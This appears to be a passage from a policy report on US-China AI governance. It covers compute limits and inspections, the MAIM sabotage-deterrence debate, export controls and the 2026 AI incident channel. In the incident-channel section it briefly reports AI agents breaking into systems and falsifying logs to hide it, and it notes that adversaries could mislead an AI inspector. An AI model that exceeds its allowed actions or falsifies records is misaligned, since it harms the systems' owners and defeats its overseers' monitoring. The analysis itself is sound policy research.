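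Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to be easy to tell from ordinary AI, while Vaynman and Volpe think outsiders usually cannot tell military AI from civilian AI. Part of this disagreement is about timing. In the first year of the table, the forbidden project would occupy an enormous building, but by the last year it could be mistaken for an ordinary small computing centre.

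Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up with more efficient training. The limit would gradually apply to universities, hospitals and small companies, and inspectors would have many more places to visit. Governments could instead restrict research on efficiency, as MIRI proposes, but this research is hard to detect because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it with a few chips. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that advances in development methods could make the agreement less effective.

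Governments might also accept that a limit on compute only buys time. If inspectors can reliably find any cluster of 1,100 chips, the limit in the example lasts about three years. If they can find clusters of 300, it lasts about four. If efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, the limit lasts nearly five years even if inspectors can't find clusters smaller than 1,100 chips. Slowing the research could therefore matter more than improving the inspections. A halt might itself slow research, because researchers find out which methods work partly by trying them on large models. But if AI systems took over much of the research, efficiency might triple in a few months.

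The threat from a secret laboratory depends on how much computing power a dangerous model would need. With 1,100 chips and three years of progress, such a laboratory could build only what 29,000 chips can build today. If superintelligence took a thousand times more computing power than that, the laboratory would need about nine years of progress. Nobody knows how much it would take, and people who think superintelligence needs only one more clever idea have little reason to trust limits on computing power.

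### What inspectors would learn

A government might keep inspectors out of a data centre because they could see a company's most valuable model, its customers' files and military work.

Chemical weapons inspectors handle this through managed access. The owner of a plant may cover sensitive equipment if he can show in another way that he isn't breaking the treaty. A data centre could do something similar with the repeated intervals. The inspectors' machines could run inside the company's building, in a sealed room with no connection to the outside, and report only whether the weights matched. Both governments would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the machines and that the answer carried no hidden message.

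Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements. Two governments could build an AI inspector together, let it read everything in a data centre, allow it to answer only "complies" or "does not comply", and then erase it. Unlike a human inspector, it could not later reveal what it had seen. But Rendall and colleagues also point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems, and a country that wanted to cheat would have plenty of time to work out how to mislead the inspector.

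A freeze would favor the country that was ahead, so China would probably want something in return, such as the right to buy more chips or a share of the income from AI. That could revive the dispute over who moves first, which helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The channel for AI incidents the two governments agreed on in September 2026 avoids this problem because neither has to admit inspectors.

### A trial that inspectors could fail

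Governments can test whether inspections work before they reach an agreement. In 1967 the United States ran an exercise, Field Test 34, in which inspectors watched the dismantling of real nuclear weapons mixed with fakes. With closer access, the inspectors were better at spotting the fakes but also learned more classified information. No treaty depended on the result, and the test gave officials a realistic idea of the trade-off.

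A similar trial for AI would need people who were trying to cheat. The organisers might arrange 40 inspections of working data centres and secretly choose 20 in which to hide a forbidden training run. The hiders would get a bonus if the inspectors missed their run. Some runs would use thousands of chips and others only a few hundred, to find the size at which inspectors began to miss them.

If the inspectors caught all 20, there would be 95 per cent confidence that the methods would catch at least 86 per cent of such runs. If they caught only 12, the methods would not be ready. The 20 honest sites matter just as much, because inspectors could catch every violation simply by accusing everyone. A false accusation every month would soon make the two governments trust each other less than before the treaty. Afterwards the inspectors would list everything they had learned about the companies'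 models and customers, and the companies would decide whether revealing that information was acceptable.

The United States could start with trial inspections between itself and Britain or another ally, since a failure there would do little harm. Success among allies would prove little about China, whose government could refuse access, delay a visit or pressure witnesses in ways that an ally wouldn't. A more convincing trial would have Chinese inspectors look for a training run that Americans had hidden in Texas, and American inspectors look for one hidden in Inner Mongolia. The smaller runs would need only a few hundred chips each, which any large AI company could lend.

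## Deterrence, export controls and crisis channels

A government that won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres can still threaten to wreck a rival's dangerous AI project, refuse to sell the rival chips, or set up an emergency line between the two governments. These measures all require less trust than a treaty, although an emergency line only works if the other side answers.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

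The best-known proposal for deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), presents it both as a policy and as roughly what great powers would do anyway. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

Suppose China sees that the United States is close to building superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, China will be at their mercy, and if they lose control, China may be destroyed along with everyone else. Either way, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. It also has the means, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres and most companies protect their secrets poorly. Washington can foresee this, so it expects a bid for dominance to fail and doesn't make one. Beijing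 holds back for the same reason.

The sabotage could take several forms, from mild to severe.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Spying | Agents find out how far the project has got |
| Hidden sabotage | An insider tampers with the training data, so the finished model performs badly |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Missiles hit the data centre |
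| Wider conflict | The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep a cyberattack from turning into a war, they want governments to explain these steps to each other beforehand, build data centres far from cities and eventually accept inspections. They prefer this to a moratorium, which they think nobody could enforce, and to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which China would notice and try to stop.

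MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state strikes before its rival has attacked anybody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

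### Whether the threat would work

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the argument for MAIM to three main claims. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 50 per cent. Critics have questioned nearly every step of the argument.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. David Abecassis of MIRI made a similar objection. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and a rival is certain to attack it, with a 60 per cent chance of success. Carrying on is then worth 20 (40 per cent of 100, minus the cost), which is better than stopping. If the attack would also do 50 worth of damage to other things, carrying on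 is worth −30 and the state stops. Sabotage may therefore have to be severe enough to risk a war before it deters anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money and time protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival down, but it is weaker than the claim that the threat of sabotage would deter the rival from racing.

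The argument also depends on timing. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a country could leap ahead by letting AI take over AI research completely, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Abecassis objected that this might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. Both of their answers can be right only if the recursion's length falls within a limited range. If China is eight months behind and needs four months to discover and disrupt an American recursion, the recursion has to take between four and eight months. China would be too late to stop a faster one, and it might be able to start its own before a slower one finished, so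 it would have less need for sabotage.

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at the recursion itself, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than the AI-assisted research companies do now. But AI systems already complete part of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision, so the change may be gradual, with no particular day on which anyone crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. However, a recursion would be harder to notice than a national blackout because it would happen inside a company's computers.

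A government might therefore act on bad intelligence. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that spies judge this correctly nine times out of ten. When they report a recursion, they will be right only half the time. Rehman and his colleagues worry about premature attacks of this kind. Hendrycks and Khoja agree the danger is real but say it comes from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM. That is partly true, but a government with a policy of sabotage has a standing reason to act on a report it might otherwise have checked again. Inspections would reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. If it did, MAIM would lead to a verified agreement, although it was meant to work without one.

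Sabotage may also become harder. For now, data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and the chip supply is fragile. But a missile strike on a data centre would not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere, and if training keeps getting cheaper, there may be many more data centres to find. MAIM is therefore most plausible for the next few years, which is about as long as Hendrycks and Khoja want it to last before verification replaces it.

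Governments have been readier to bomb the nuclear programmes of weak countries than those of strong ones. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger programme in secret. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither country did. If that pattern holds for AI, the United States and China would mostly use spying and hidden sabotage, which are the steps least likely to stop a determined rival.

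Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a state could launch an unfinished, unsafe AGI to beat its rival, because the advantage of being first is so large. The threat of sabotage could add to the pressure to launch early, because a project is most vulnerable before it is finished.

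### Preparing to come second

Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, has since helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, however it unfolds, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the weapons that a rival's AI might produce.

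They draw on the Cold War nuclear rivalry, which became more stable once both superpowers had missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Neither could then hope to disarm the other, so neither had to fire first in a crisis. The equivalent for AI might be a power grid that still works when engineers disconnect it from the internet, or a nuclear command system that a rival's AI could not break into. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this lowers *W*, the winner's gain over the loser, which makes it easier for trust to restrain both states.

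Rideout and MAIM conflict over whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM only works as a deterrent if the projects stay vulnerable. If the United States moved its AI research from one huge site to ten fortified ones, Frelinger and Mueller might call this a sensible precaution, but a Chinese planner who believed in MAIM could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

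Resilience does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because developers can go as fast as before. It might also be impossible against a superintelligence that could invent weapons faster than anyone could invent defences. If progress is more gradual, resilience looks like the safest of these strategies, since most of the preparations would also help against ordinary hackers.

### Keeping chips from a rival

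Export controls could slow a rival without threatening to attack it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A country with fewer chips can often train the same model later, once better methods reduce the computing needed. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a country with a third of the computing power would wait about a year.

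| Rival's chips compared with the leader's | Delay before it can do the same training run in the same time |
|---|---|
| A half | 8 months |
| A fifth | 18 months |
| A tenth | 25 months |

These figures assume that the rival learns every new method as soon as the leader does. The rival could shorten the delay by putting all its chips into one project, whereas the leader's chips are split among competing companies.

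People who want the United States to keep a comfortable lead hope it would use the extra time to make its systems safe, but export controls do nothing to ensure that. The controls also do little about drones, which can run on cheap chips that China makes itself.

American export policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls, then reversed the decision that summer. In December Trump said China could buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence but that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve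 humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. If so, Beijing prefers to depend on its own factories even though this slows its AI companies down, which a government in a desperate hurry would be unlikely to do.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and also limited Chinese access to chips in other countries' data centres. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* gives estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would have got nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the United States could stop both, China would lose about 40 per cent of its computing power. By the same arithmetic as in the table, this would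 delay China by five to six months.

Whether half a year is worth having depends on how China reacts. Its Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures. China could have reinstated its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended as part of a trade truce, but on 24 November it extended the suspension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but added, "We do have many options."

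The controls have not yet set off a rapid cycle of retaliation, partly because Beijing can negotiate with President Trump. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero described Trump as Xi Jinping's "best option" for stopping a "spiral of additional export controls". She said Chinese officials also blame the latest rules on divisions within the American government. They might react more sharply if they thought the president had a settled plan to keep China weak.

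Washington would struggle to prove that it had no such plan, because a control meant to gain time for safety research looks exactly like one meant to secure American dominance. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a reason that would fit either aim. The controls could also make a war over Taiwan slightly more tempting to China, because the fewer Taiwanese chips it can buy, the less it loses if the factories there stop.

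Export controls could also make a later treaty harder to verify by pushing China to make its own chips. Inspectors would find it easier to count chips China had bought from Nvidia than chips made in Chinese factories, unless China let them into those factories. China might be reluctant to do that after spending years trying to escape foreign control of its chips.

### The channel for AI incidents

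American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own version of the announcement. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the Chinese one.

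| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The choice of wording is mostly a matter of politeness, but it could confuse people who use the term for something nobody has built yet.

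The two governments disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. A Chinese spokesman linked it to global AI governance centred on the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the calls.

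If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake, the company would have to notice before Washington could warn Beijing. That may take a while if the agent hides its actions, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do by falsifying logs. The company would then have to tell the federal government. California's law gives developers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, and the reports go to state officials, not to the White House. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other, as well as technical staff to do the work.

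In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about their differences with China.

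Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control in general. Even Bessent's version would allow a general to order an operation and let software choose every target.

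The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By the end of the month, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened.

### Older crisis channels

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to think and made mistranslation less likely.

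The 1963 agreement said the line was for emergencies but didn't define an emergency, so the lack of a definition in 2026 won't necessarily make the channel fail. But the 1963 agreement did specify where each end would be, what machines both sides would use and which cities the cable would pass through. A definition also matters more for AI, because the staff of an incident channel have to decide which of many break-ins to report, whereas a leader can tell when he is in a nuclear crisis.

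The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, American aircraft took off from the Mediterranean fleet, which Soviet ships were watching. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to help the *Liberty*, and the Soviet government could check this by watching where they flew. After a break-in by an AI agent, Beijing would find it harder to check an American explanation. Washington could make its explanation more convincing by having the agent's company shut it down at once and, if the company was willing, share its logs.

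Crisis channels also work only if both sides are willing to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent emergencies between the American and Soviet navies, whose warships had been following each other closely. In 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet ships had collided in the Sea of Japan. The agreement banned ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on each other and required each navy to give warning of dangerous exercises, but it did not limit the size of either fleet. Naval officers met every year, usually in private, to review complaints, and serious incidents became rarer.

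The United States and China already have similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which their navies met in Shanghai on 18–20 November to review, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two countries could add rules for AI-controlled ships and aircraft, such as a minimum distance from crewed ships and a signal showing that nobody is on board. Similar rules for AI agents on the internet would be harder to enforce because an agent that breaks into a power company's systems, unlike a ship that cuts across another's bow, doesn't show which country it came from.

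Channels and rules like these mainly reduce the risk that an accident becomes a war. They do not stop either country from building more weapons or racing to superintelligence, and they may also conflict with the other measures. In November China Daily complained that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Sabotage would be a bigger problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. But if China knew that the United States secretly damaged Chinese AI projects, it would have little reason to believe an American official who called to say that a break-in was an accident.
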